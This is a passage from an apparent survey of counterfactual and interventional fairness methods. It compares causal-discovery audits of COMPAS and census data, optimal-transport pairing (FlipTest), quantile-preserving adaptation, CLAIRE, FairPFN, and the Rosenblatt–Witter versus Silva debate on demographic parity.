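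Restrictions can also reverse the conclusion. When Valério and colleagues forbade an arrow from A to one of the features, the estimate dropped to 0.4 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 7. The data and the model had not changed, so an auditor who wrongly forbade that arrow would have cleared an unfair model with some confidence.

The COMPAS audit covered three models that predicted reoffending without using race as an input. It assumed that race, age and sex come before the other features and don't affect each other. The table shows how often a prediction would change if the defendant's race changed.

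| Model | White defendants: "won't reoffend" becomes "will" | Black defendants: "will reoffend" becomes "won't" |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

These intervals are narrow because they cover only disagreement between the learned graphs. Every graph used linear equations with additive noise, which assumes that people keep their ranks, and none allowed for hidden common causes or selection.

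Without domain knowledge, the audit found no clear discrimination in the census data, but the results were very uncertain. With a similar ordering of the variables, it found with high confidence that there was unfairness to women. This result is based on only ten resamples, and the paper's table lists 29 distinct classes of graphs for them, more than ten resamples could produce.

The ordering also raised the uncertainty score for the census graphs, from 0.50 to 0.67. Valério and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had previously assigned high confidence to unrealistic arrows. They also suggest that a rise like this means the data don't support the new restriction, but that explanation is less plausible here because it implies that the data count against the claim that people's education doesn't determine their sex.

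### How far the algorithms disagree

Valério and colleagues used a single discovery algorithm, but the choice of algorithm can also affect the result. Binkytė and colleagues applied four algorithms to five variables from COMPAS: PC, FCI, GES and SBCN, which was designed for studying discrimination. PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. The estimated total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points.

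Reversing only the edge between race and age changed an indirect effect from 9.6 points against non-white defendants to 6.4 points in their favour. Neither race nor age plausibly affects the other. They are more likely to be related through selection or a hidden common cause, and PC and GES assume that neither exists.

On the census data, only SBCN found a direct arrow from sex to income. The other three algorithms therefore implied a direct effect of zero, whereas Mahajan's package attributed 16.5 points of the income gap to the direct effect. Under the PC and FCI graphs, the indirect effect through age and marital status could be anywhere from −0.3 to 18.4 points, depending on how the undirected edges are oriented.

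*Causal Humility* (2026) also finds large differences between the PC, FCI and GES graphs for the census data. It recommends distinguishing between routes that are absent from a learned graph and routes whose direction the algorithm couldn't determine. Even a route's absence is not evidence that a social mechanism doesn't exist, because the absence depends on the variables recorded and the algorithm used. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares learned graphs with one that experts drew for heart failure patients, a benchmark that most fairness datasets lack.

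Choosing a graph often depends heavily on domain knowledge. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* first applies the FCI algorithm to the COMPAS dataset, which yields a class of candidate graphs. It then uses domain knowledge to rule out arrows from criminal history to age, sex or race, arrows among those three attributes, and arrows from the current charge to earlier convictions. That leaves one graph for each sensitive attribute.

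### Why interventional fairness needs less

Interventional fairness requires that predictions would have the same distribution if everyone were in group 0 as if everyone were in group 1. Developers can also name admissible features, such as strength for a construction job, and require the distributions to match when those features are held at any given values.

This criterion doesn't depend on what would have happened to a particular person, so it avoids the problem of pairing each person's scores. The adjusted score X − 10A satisfies it under both the original equation and the reflected one, but is counterfactually fair only under the original.

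It also requires less knowledge of the graph. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that if there are no admissible features, the effect of A on a predictor is identified exactly when no undirected edge touches A, even if other edges are undirected. They then train a predictor on all the features, with a penalty for differences between the two distributions. In data on 32,581 borrowers, every feature was a descendant of age, so the non-descendant rule left no features to predict from, but their method still produced a usable predictor. They say the method doesn't extend to counterfactual fairness, because identifying counterfactuals on partly known graphs is still an open problem.

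If some edges at A remain undirected, the developer can list the possible sets of direct causes of A and penalise the largest unfairness under any of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, tested this with graphs that PC had learned from simulated data. With ten variables, their method's unfairness was 0.119, compared with 0.128 for the non-descendant rule and 0.150 for leaving out A. Their method was also more accurate than the non-descendant rule, but none of the three brought unfairness close to zero. PC's mistakes are a likely reason. Without background knowledge, recall in the search for A's possible causes was only 27 per cent, and supplying half of the true arrows raised it to 40 per cent.

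Chikahara tries to reduce such mistakes by learning a graph over clusters of variables, which needs fewer statistical tests. In simulations with 45 variables in 15 clusters, unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 and 0.052 for the methods of Zuo and Li. The results varied so much between datasets that the size of this advantage is uncertain.

### The least knowledge that is enough

The causal knowledge a developer needs depends on the guarantee and on whether the predictor uses descendants of A.

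| Guarantee | Knowledge that is enough |
|---|---|
| Interventional fairness, using any features | The direct causes of A |
| A limit on interventional unfairness, using any features | A list of possible sets of direct causes that includes the true one |
| Counterfactual fairness, using only non-descendants | A set of features that A definitely doesn't affect |
| Counterfactual fairness, using descendants | The graph, and how each person's values in one group relate to their values in the other |

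All the rows assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias, except that the third row needs neither assumption if the developer knows from other evidence which features A doesn't affect. If the developer instead uses an algorithm to find those features, the guarantee also depends on the algorithm classifying them correctly.

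## Constructing counterfactuals or fair features without a graph

Two families of methods are available to developers who have neither a causal graph nor a defensible claim about how people's scores in one group relate to their scores in the other. The first pairs each person with a counterpart in the other group and treats the counterpart's record as the counterfactual. The second trains a neural network to extract features that should be free of the group's influence.

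### Pairing people at the lowest cost

Optimal transport, the cheapest way of turning one distribution into another, can supply the pairs. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, use it to do this without any structural equations. The university would look for a map T that moves each score in group 0 to a score in group 1 and minimises

E[(X − T(X))² | A = 0],

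on condition that the moved scores have the same distribution as the actual scores in group 1. If the groups differ in size or many people share a value, the method can split a person between several counterparts, each with a weight.

An example with two applicants from each group shows how the cost determines the pairs. Those in group 0 scored 55 and 65, and those in group 1 scored 65 and 75.

| Pairing | Total squared distance | Total distance |
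|---|---|---|
| 55 with 65, and 65 with 75 | 200 | 20 |
| 55 with 75, and 65 with 65 | 400 | 20 |

The first pairing, which keeps everyone's rank, has the lower squared cost. In the full running example, the optimal map adds ten points to every score, so it sends 65 to 75. The reflected equation, X = 70 − U, would produce the second pairing, which fits the data equally well and is rejected only because its squared cost is higher. If the cost were plain distance, the two pairings would have the same cost.

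Choosing the optimal transport map therefore amounts to choosing the rank-preserving equation. De Lara and colleagues defend this choice by citing the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a counterfactual concerns the most similar alternative world. Similarity is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence about causes, and if the reflected equation is true, the most similar counterpart is the wrong one.

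The condition on T also contains a causal assumption. It requires that the scores people in group 0 would have had in group 1 be distributed like group 1's actual scores, which follows from ignorability. In the earlier example where birthplace widened the gap between the groups to 12 points, the map would raise scores by an average of 12 points, although changing a person's group would add only 10.

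With several features, the map changes them together. De Lara and colleagues estimated such a map from the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. It mapped a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, whereas a flip test would have left both measurements unchanged.

### Auditing a program with matched pairs

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson's *FlipTest* uses such pairs to audit programs that make yes-or-no decisions.

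1. Learn a map from one group's records to the other's, for instance from women to men.
2. Run the program on each woman's record and on her counterpart's.
3. Collect the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's. This collection, the flipset, has a negative part (women the program rejects while accepting their counterparts) and a positive part (the reverse).
4. Average the differences between these women and their counterparts, feature by feature, to find features that might explain the decisions.

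If the university admits everyone with a raw score of at least 65, the negative flipset contains all members of group 0 who scored at least 55 but below 65. If it uses the adjusted score, X − 10A, instead, the positive and negative flipsets are both empty. FlipTest therefore gives the opposite results to an ordinary flip test and agrees with counterfactual fairness under the original equation.

An exact map covers only the people in the sample and can change greatly from one sample to the next. FlipTest approximates it with two competing neural networks. One is trained to generate counterparts, with a penalty for those too far from the original people, and the other is trained to distinguish the counterparts from real records.

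The researchers tried this on an invented hiring dataset in which men tended to have shorter hair and more work experience. They trained the hiring model with a method that equalises hiring rates, and it hired 30 per cent of women and 27 per cent of men. Among 10,000 women, the model rejected 715 whose counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it rejected. The 715 rejected women tended to have short hair and more experience than the average woman. The similar hiring rates concealed that the model had raised the number of women hired by favouring long hair.

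The same figures show the approximation's error. With an exact map, the sizes of the two parts of the flipset would differ by the gap in hiring, about 300 people, but they differ by 500.

On law school data, *FlipTest* compares its pairs with counterfactuals from Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model. The program under audit predicted whether a student would finish in the top half of the class. The negative flipset contained 811 students with the causal model and 835 with transport, and the positive flipset was empty with both. The paper concludes that the method can give nearly identical results without a causal model. But flipsets of similar size can contain different people, and the transport flipset contained Black applicants with higher grades and exam scores. The agreement is also weak evidence that either method is right, because both assume that nothing else links race with students'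 marks.

Matching whole distributions can change features that group membership doesn't affect. The researchers also audited a classifier built on Chicago police data, which marked people at high risk of involvement in a shooting. One of their tests compared only people labelled high risk in the data. The white people in that set were all quite young, while the Black people's ages varied more, so the map paired some older Black people with younger white people. Read as a counterfactual, this pairing would mean that changing a person's race makes them younger. The map has no way to specify that race doesn't affect age.

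FlipTest doesn't claim to find causes. It presents a large flipset as a reason to investigate further, and notes that disparate impact law in the United States doesn't require proof of a causal link. An auditor can use it to flag a model for investigation without making any causal assumptions, but would need them to claim that a particular woman would have got the job had she been a man.

### When transport and a causal model agree

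De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport with squared distance gives the same counterfactuals as a structural causal model under four conditions:

- No other feature causes A, and no hidden factor affects both A and the features.
- A person's record and group together determine their background noise.
- The records have continuous distributions with finite variance.
- The causal model's own map from one group's records to the other's is the gradient of a convex function.

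For a single score, the last condition means that the map never reverses the order of two people's scores. For several features, it also requires symmetry. If slightly raising a person's first feature would raise their counterpart's second feature by some amount, then raising the person's second feature by the same small step must raise the counterpart's first feature by that same amount.

Linear models with additive noise satisfy the last two conditions if their noise is continuous with finite variance. In such a model, changing the group shifts every record by the same amount, so the developer can use the difference between the groups' averages instead of computing a transport map. Some nonlinear models also satisfy both conditions, including those in which changing the group stretches all the features by one common factor and then shifts them.

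De Lara and colleagues also give a simple model that fails:

X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = A X₁² + U₂.

Moving a person from group 0 to group 1 leaves the first feature, X₁, unchanged and adds X₁² to the second. This breaks the symmetry that an optimal transport map must have, because the counterpart's second feature depends on the person's first, but the counterpart's first feature doesn't depend on the person's second. The optimal map must therefore change X₁ for some people. The developer would see nothing wrong in the data, since the counterparts match group 1's distribution perfectly.

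The theorem is most useful to someone who can justify a general claim, such as "the effects are linear", without knowing any of the coefficients. A developer with no causal knowledge can't rely on it, because checking the fourth condition requires some knowledge of the map that transport is meant to replace.

De Lara and colleagues used the pairs to train predictors, penalizing the squared difference between the predictions for a person and their counterpart. On the law school data, they measured unfairness with both transport pairs and a linear causal model, and the two measures were almost identical throughout, as the theorem predicts when the true model is linear. But the linear model didn't fit perfectly and gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. Transport avoids such impossible records because its counterparts must follow the other group's distribution.

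Developers can abuse the freedom to choose pairs. De Lara and colleagues prove that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, some way of pairing people makes it look counterfactually fair. They conclude that developers must be able to justify their pairing.

### Matching one variable at a time along a graph

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, also match ranks, but follow a causal graph. In their example, gender affects education and salary, education affects salary, and a bank wants to predict whether a woman will repay a loan.

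1. Find the woman's rank in education among women, and give her the education of a man with the same rank among men.
2. Find her rank in salary among women with her actual education.
3. Give her the salary of a man with that rank among men who have her new education.

A longer graph needs more steps, and causes are always handled before their effects. The published software estimates the ranks with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Developers can also exempt resolving variables, which the group affects in an acceptable way, so that they keep their actual values.

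In the earlier model, the group affects both advanced courses and test scores. The applicant who took one course more than the group 0 average and scored 65 would have taken three more in group 1 and scored 75. Transport gives the same answer because the model is linear. But if the university accepts the influence of courses and exempts them, the graph-based method gives a score of 69. Transport alone can't make this distinction because it doesn't identify which effects pass through courses.

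In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) call the two approaches quite similar for continuous variables. The approaches can still give different results for the same individual. Suppose maths and reading marks are normally distributed in both groups, each with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The two marks are independent in group 0 and have a correlation of 0.6 in group 1. An applicant in group 0 has 70 in maths and 60 in reading.

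| Method | Maths in group 1 | Reading in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph with an arrow from maths to reading | 70 | 66 |
| Graph with an arrow from reading to maths | 68 | 60 |
| Optimal transport, no graph | 69.5 | 63.2 |

All three methods reproduce group 1's distribution exactly, so we can't tell from the records which is right. Transport doesn't require choosing an arrow, but its compromise is incorrect under both graphs.

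Plečko and Meinshausen state their assumptions, which are that the graph is correct, that nothing in it causes A, that there are no hidden common causes, and that everyone keeps their rank on each variable among people with the same values of its direct causes. They show that if only the last assumption is wrong, as under the reflected equation, the method no longer guarantees counterfactual fairness. It still guarantees that, when there are no exempt variables, the adapted features and any predictions based on them have the same distribution in every group.

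### Occupations and other categories

Ranks and distances make little sense for an occupation or a neighbourhood. It isn't obvious whether the male counterpart of a female nurse is a nurse, a paramedic or an electrician. Fernandes Machado and colleagues propose turning each category into a set of probabilities.

1. Train a classifier to predict the category from the person's other features, and replace the category with the predicted probabilities.
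2. Use optimal transport to move these probabilities from one group's distribution to the other's.
3. If the application needs a category, pick the most probable one.

This avoids ranking the categories in an arbitrary order. One version of the second step converts the probabilities to log-ratios, assumes these are normally distributed and applies a standard formula. Another works on the probabilities directly, using a cost function designed for them.

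However, the first step discards a person's actual category. The probabilities depend only on the other features, so a nurse and an electrician who are otherwise identical receive the same probabilities and the same counterfactual occupation. The method implicitly assumes that, once those features are known, a person's actual category does not help predict their counterfactual one.

In an example with German borrowers, one person wanted a loan for a car, but the simplest of four classifiers gave probabilities of 40.9 per cent for a car, 42.4 per cent for equipment and 16.8 per cent for anything else. Picking the most probable category would change the purpose of the loan from a car to equipment even if the borrower's group stayed the same.

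### Learning features from generated counterfactuals

The second family of methods searches for fair inputs to a predictor. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) present one such method, CLAIRE, in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*. They accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model, and aim to replace a specific graph with general assumptions. (This is a different team from Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, who generated counterfactuals with a known set of non-descendants.)

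The motivating example for CLAIRE is a salary prediction. Race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. A developer who wrongly assumes that the car affects salary, rather than the reverse, would think that race doesn't affect the choice of car and would use that choice as a safe feature. CLAIRE tries to avoid this mistake in four steps.

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each person's features and outcome into a code H and to reconstruct them from H and the group. A penalty pushes H to have the same distribution in every group.
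2. Draw several values of H for each person, decode them with a different group, and average the results. This is the person's generated counterfactual.
3. Train a second network to turn features into a representation Z, from which a predictor estimates the outcome. Penalise differences between the Z of a person's actual features and the Z of their counterfactual features.
4. Add an invariance penalty, which favours representations that predict the outcome in the same way in every group.

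For each group a, the last step adds to the prediction error R a term

λ (dRₐ(w f)/dw)², evaluated at w = 1,

where f is the predictor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the error in one group, the derivative isn't zero and the predictor pays a penalty. The aim is to exclude features like the car, whose relationship with salary may differ between groups.

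Ma and colleagues assume that nothing causes the sensitive attribute. They also assume that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group, while its relationship with other features may vary. This second assumption fails if employers pay one group less for the same education. The penalty would then discourage the model from using education, even though education is a real cause of salary. Conversely, if people of all races spend their salaries on cars in the same way, the penalty would do little to exclude the car as a feature.

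Third, the method assumes that a person's background can be inferred from features and outcome alone, because the encoder in the first step doesn't receive the group. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both scored 65 and had the same later outcome. The encoder gives them the same distribution of H, so the decoder produces the same group 1 record for both. But the group 1 applicant's score should stay at 65, and the group 0 applicant's should rise to 75.

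The representation Z has a similar problem, because the published algorithm computes it from the features alone. In the running example, a predictor that sees only the score can't compute the adjusted score X − 10A, so to be exactly fair it would have to give the same output at 65 and 75, at 75 and 85, and so on.

Ma and colleagues tested CLAIRE with race as the sensitive attribute. They measured unfairness by comparing the distributions of predictions for different races, using counterfactuals from a causal model they treated as the truth. These results are for the better of two versions, the one that trains H against an adversary.

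| Predictor | Law school: error | Unfairness | Census: accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.952 | 0.000 | 74.5% | 0.000 |
| All features | 0.896 | 65.656 | 81.5% | 5.217 |
| All features except race | 0.909 | 10.093 | 80.9% | 1.983 |
| Hidden variables from the assumed causal model | 0.932 | 0.019 | 74.5% | 0.025 |
| CLAIRE | 0.910 | 0.018 | 78.0% | 0.023 |

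CLAIRE appears to be as fair as a predictor built from the assumed causal model, and more accurate. The law school result is surprisingly good, since CLAIRE lost almost no accuracy using the same two marks as the predictor without race. The unfairness figures must be rescaled, because 65 is far larger than any possible difference between grades. They are therefore useful only for comparing predictors.

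The measure is also weaker than counterfactual fairness. It tests interventional fairness, because it compares distributions of predictions rather than each person's factual and counterfactual predictions. Nobody knows whether the causal models used for scoring describe real students or workers.

In a simulation with four groups, reversing the arrows at the misleading feature in the developer's graph raised the unfairness of a predictor based on hidden variables from 3.07 to 3.79. CLAIRE, which uses no graph, had an unfairness of 2.58. This supports the claim that a wrong graph can do more harm than no graph, although CLAIRE was still far from perfectly fair.

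### Comparing a predictor with one that knows the group

*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* trains an encoder to turn features into a representation Z, instead of generating counterfactuals. It also trains two predictors, one that uses only Z and one that uses both Z and the group. The encoder is trained to make the first predictor accurate and to close the gap in performance between the two. If the second predictor can't do better than the first, the group adds no information about the outcome once Z is known.

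A representation with this property can still carry the group's influence, although the method assumes it doesn't. Suppose later success equals the raw test score plus luck, because employers reward whatever the test measures. The encoder can then set Z = X. Knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction, so the gap is zero, but the applicant who scored 65 would get a prediction ten points higher in group 1. The gap doesn't reveal this ten-point advantage because it affects both Z and the outcome.

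On the law school data, the method had an error of 0.900, compared with 0.870 for a linear regression on all the features. The method reduced a measure of the distance between distributions of predictions from 0.522 to 0.009. A gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, also scored 0.009 when trained without race and sex, but it was less accurate than predicting the average grade for everyone. A linear regression on the same inputs scored 0.097, so the measure depends heavily on the learning algorithm as well as on the information in the features.

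For yes-or-no predictions, the paper used an index of inequality from economics. Each person gets a benefit

b = prediction − actual outcome + 1,

and the index is zero when everyone's benefit is equal. On the census data, the method lowered one version of the index to 0.090, from 0.142 for gradient boosting on all features. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to high and low earners, rose from 73.0 to 77.8 per cent.

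The formula contains neither the sensitive attribute nor any counterfactual. A program that predicted every outcome correctly would give everyone a benefit of 1 and achieve a perfect index of zero, even if discrimination had caused those outcomes. The improvement shows that the method spread its errors more evenly between people, not that anyone's prediction would have stayed the same in another group.

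### Training on thousands of invented causal models

FairPFN, which Robertson and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves the causal modelling to an earlier stage. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted to tables of data. Its training repeats four steps many times.

1. Generate a random structural causal model in which the sensitive attribute affects other variables but has no causes.
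2. Use the model to produce a table of records with outcomes.
3. Remove the arrows that leave the sensitive attribute, and compute the outcomes again with the same background noise.
4. Train the network to predict the new outcomes from the original table.

A developer can then give the trained network a real table and get predictions without supplying a graph or any equations. The causal assumptions are now in the program that generates the random models, which determines which kinds of graph, equation and noise appear in training, and how often.

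This matters when different causal models produce the same table. The table then gives the network no way to distinguish them, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of their answers, weighted by how often the generator produces each model. FairPFN predicts yes-or-no outcomes, but the problem is easier to see with a numerical outcome. Suppose the records show that later success equals a person's X minus their group's average X. In one model that fits, X = 60 + 10A + U and success is U. In another, belonging to group 1 reverses the effect of U on both, so X = 70 − U and success is −U in that group.

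Without the group's influence, a member of group 1 who scored 75 would have a success of 5 in the first model and −5 in the second. If the generator produces both models equally often, the network predicts 0 for this person and everyone else in group 1. The applicant in group 0 who scored 65 gets a prediction of 5, because both models agree about group 0. Under either model, that prediction would fall to 0 if the applicant were in group 1, so averaging the two models produces a predictor that is unfair under both.

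A generator that rarely reverses ranks would give a prediction close to 5 in both worlds if the first model is true. The developer would then rely on rank preservation, as with optimal transport, but the assumption would come from the frequencies in someone else's training data. The method would also still assume that nothing causes the sensitive attribute. If birthplace affected both group and score, and the table didn't record it, the network would treat the 12-point gap as the effect of the group.

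## Whether a group statistic can replace the causal model

An auditor can check demographic parity with only a list of predictions and group labels. If parity guaranteed counterfactual fairness, developers wouldn't need graphs, equations or paired records. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are "basically equivalent". They prove a theorem in each direction, but the one that goes from parity to counterfactual fairness lets the analyst choose the causal model.

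### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Rosenblatt and Witter show that if the background variables are independent of the group, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof averages the definition of counterfactual fairness over a whole group.

1. For each person in group 0, counterfactual fairness requires the same distribution of predictions whether the group stays at 0 or changes to 1.
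2. Average both distributions over everyone in group 0. One average is the actual distribution of predictions in group 0. The other is the distribution that group 0 would get if all its members were in group 1.
3. Since background variables have the same distribution in both groups, the people moved from group 0 would get the same spread of predictions as the people already in group 1. The two groups' actual distributions must therefore match.

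An auditor can use this to reject a predictor without knowing the structural equations. The university's raw score averages 60 in one group and 70 in the other, so it can't be counterfactually fair if the assumption holds.

The third step relies on ignorability, and the theorem fails without it. In the earlier example where more members of group 1 were born in cities, the score X − 10A is counterfactually fair, but its group averages are 61 and 63. Among admitted applicants, the same score averages 71.4 in group 0 and 65.1 in group 1. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes a similar problem with photographs, which often contain features correlated with the sensitive attribute but not caused by it. A classifier that uses such a feature can be counterfactually fair and still treat the groups differently on average.

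The theorem also applies only when every causal route from the group is forbidden. If the university accepts the influence of advanced courses, the permitted score X − 4A averages 60 in one group and 66 in the other.

Kusner and colleagues had already discussed the connection in an appendix to their 2017 paper, where they prove that parity follows if the predictor's background variables can be calculated exactly from the record and group. Otherwise parity can fail, as it does in the earlier pass-or-fail example. The university predicts success with probability 1 for a quarter of group 0, and with probability one third for three quarters of group 1. The two groups have the same average prediction, but their predictions are distributed differently.

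### From parity to counterfactual fairness

The converse theorem has a very short proof. Given any predictor that satisfies parity, we can declare its output u to be a latent variable, meaning a hidden cause. Parity makes u independent of the group, as a background variable should be. We can then define a new predictor that returns u whatever the group is. Changing the group can't change its output, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

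This proves only that the predictor is fair under some causal model, which may not be the true one. Suppose the university admits the top quarter of group 0 and the bottom quarter of group 1. This rule satisfies parity, and the proof makes it counterfactually fair by treating admission itself as the hidden cause. But under X = 60 + 10A + U, everyone the rule admits would have been rejected had they belonged to the other group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a university meets parity by admitting only women who faced few barriers.

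Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* shows parity to be insufficient when someone specifies the causal model in advance. Their theorem covers the case where an analyst has only a predictor and can build any causal model. That makes "basically equivalent" a misleading summary, because counterfactual fairness is a claim about what would have happened to real people.

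Silva calls the mistake reification, which here means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. A number calculated from someone's record doesn't become a background variable just because it has the same distribution in every group.

### A correlation that no data can reveal

Silva also gives a counterexample in which group membership is ignorable, so neither hidden common causes nor selection is to blame. Each person has two potential scores, X₀ and X₁, one for each group. The two scores are jointly normal, with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. The predictor standardises a person's score within their own group:

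Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

Predictions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so parity holds exactly. The university can estimate both means and both standard deviations from its records, but not ρ, because it never sees both scores for the same person.

Take a person in group 0 whose prediction is z. In group 1, their prediction would be normally distributed with

mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ².

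The actual prediction is certain, so its distribution matches that of the counterfactual prediction only if ρ = 1. For the applicant who scored 65, the actual prediction is 0.5, but the counterfactual prediction would be −0.5 if ρ = −1.

Over all applicants, the root-mean-square difference between actual and counterfactual predictions is √(2(1 − ρ)) standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the difference is 4.5 points when ρ = 0.9, 10 points when ρ = 0.5 and 20 points when ρ = −1, but the parity check gives the same perfect result in all three cases.

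Parity can appear to be enough when an equation has already fixed ρ. Suppose the university trusts X = 60 + 10A + U and considers only predictors of the form aX + bA + c. Parity then requires b = −10a, so the predictor is a rescaled version of the adjusted score and is counterfactually fair. Silva points out that this result depends on the strong causal assumption. The equation implies that everyone's two scores differ by exactly ten points.

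### The law school rerun

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. They tested three methods attributed to Kusner and colleagues, an ordinary regression on all the inputs, and two simple rules that adjust the regression's predictions to satisfy parity.

One rule assumes predictions are normally distributed. It measures how many standard deviations a person's prediction is above or below their group's average, then gives them the prediction that is the same number of standard deviations above or below the population average. The other rule drops the normality assumption and matches ranks, so someone at the 70th percentile of their group gets the prediction at the 70th percentile of the population.

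They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the groups' average ranks. A small p-value is evidence that the distributions differ.

| Method | Parity test: p-value | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |
| All inputs except race and sex | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.933 |
| Inferred knowledge (level 2) | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Residuals (level 3) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Rule based on standard deviations | 0.983 | 0.919 |
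| Rule based on ranks | 0.998 | 0.921 |

The two simple rules were more accurate than the knowledge-based predictor, and the test found no difference between groups for any of the three. The paper's abstract claims that the rules beat all existing methods on fairness and accuracy, but on these data the residual method had a lower error than either rule, although it failed the parity test.

Rosenblatt and Witter interpret a p-value of 0.951 as meaning that parity is very likely, but a p-value is not the probability that the groups have the same distribution. They acknowledge that the test can miss differences between groups with the same median. The knowledge-based predictor may also have passed partly because it had so little predictive power. Tian and colleagues got an error of 0.940 on similar data by predicting the same grade for everyone, and a constant prediction satisfies parity automatically.

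Silva has several objections to the comparison. The method labelled level 1 in the rerun leaves out race and sex, whereas the original level 1 uses only variables that race and sex don't affect. Silva considers these diametrically opposed. The rerun also presents the residual method as "ostensibly" counterfactually fair even though it doesn't satisfy parity. In Silva's view, that confuses a definition with its application to a causal model that may be wrong.

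If the additive equations were correct and the residuals were independent of race and sex, any predictor based on the residuals would satisfy parity. Kusner and colleagues noted in their appendix that the data could falsify this prediction, and the rerun seems to have done so. The residuals from the entrance exam differed between groups with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Subtracting the average effects of race and sex doesn't ensure that the residuals have the same distribution in all four groups.

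The two sides also disagree about rankings. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a fair method should preserve the order of people within each group. In their example of 40 Black men, their simple rules kept the order given by the ordinary regression, while the methods attributed to Kusner and colleagues changed it greatly. Silva replies that methods using different information will rank people differently when grades are hard to predict. In a similar test, he applied the rank rule to students' actual grades and to the regression's predictions. The two orders agreed poorly, so it isn't clear why a fair predictor should preserve the regression's order in particular.

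Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem that counterfactual fairness implies parity holds under its assumption about the background variables, and the test it provides remains valid. The converse fails for any causal model fixed in advance. Some later work nevertheless accepts the full equivalence. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites both theorems and rejects counterfactual fairness partly because of them. It also objects that counterfactuals require a causal graph, but the graph would be unnecessary if an auditor could check parity instead.

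### How the source of bias determines the statistic

Even when counterfactual fairness implies a group statistic, it need not be parity. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) considers two others. Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group. Calibration requires that, among people with the same prediction, outcomes have the same distribution in every group.

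Let N be the part of a person's record that the group A doesn't affect. A counterfactually fair predictor that doesn't take A as an input must be a function of N. Each group statistic then depends on how N, A and the outcome Y are related in the data.

| Source of bias | What happens | Relationship in the data | Matching statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The group affects how outcomes are recorded | N is independent of A | Demographic parity |
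| Selection on the label | Outcome and group affect who enters the data | N is independent of A, given Y | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | N and group affect who enters the data | Y is independent of A, given N | Calibration |

Their example of measurement error is reoffending, where race may affect whether the police report a crime without affecting whether someone commits it. For selection on predictors, they give the example of a bank whose records cover only people who chose to deal with it.

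Suppose, as an example of selection on the label, that half the people in a richer group and half in a poorer group have a disease. A symptom appears in 80 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy people. A hospital has laboratory records for everyone in the richer group, but in the poorer group it has records for everyone who is ill and only a quarter of those who are healthy. A program that predicts disease whenever the symptom is present is counterfactually fair, because income doesn't affect the symptom.

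| Measured in the hospital's records | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| People the program predicts are ill | 68% | 50% |
| Ill people it predicts are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy people it predicts are ill | 20% | 20% |
| People it predicts are ill who really are | 94% | 80% |

The program fails parity because, in the records, illness is more common in the poorer group. In the causal graph, the only path from the symptom to the group runs through the disease and then through entry into the records. Once we know whether someone is ill, we therefore learn nothing more about the symptom from their income group, so the program satisfies equalized odds. It fails calibration because a positive prediction is more often correct in the group with more illness.

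An auditor who attributed the gap to measurement error would require parity, and one who attributed it to selection on predictors would require calibration. Both would reject this program. An auditor needs the causal graph to know which failures matter, and can't avoid the choice by requiring all three statistics, because they are generally incompatible.

Anthis and Veitch tested the correspondence on census income data by inventing a group attribute and assigning it to half the people. They made the attribute affect the recorded race, then added each kind of bias. For each record, their fair predictor averages the prediction with the group set to 0 and the prediction with it set to 1, weighted by group size. The table gives the size of the gap between groups on each statistic.

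| Statistic | Gap with measurement error | Gap with selection on the label | Gap with selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | 0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | 0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

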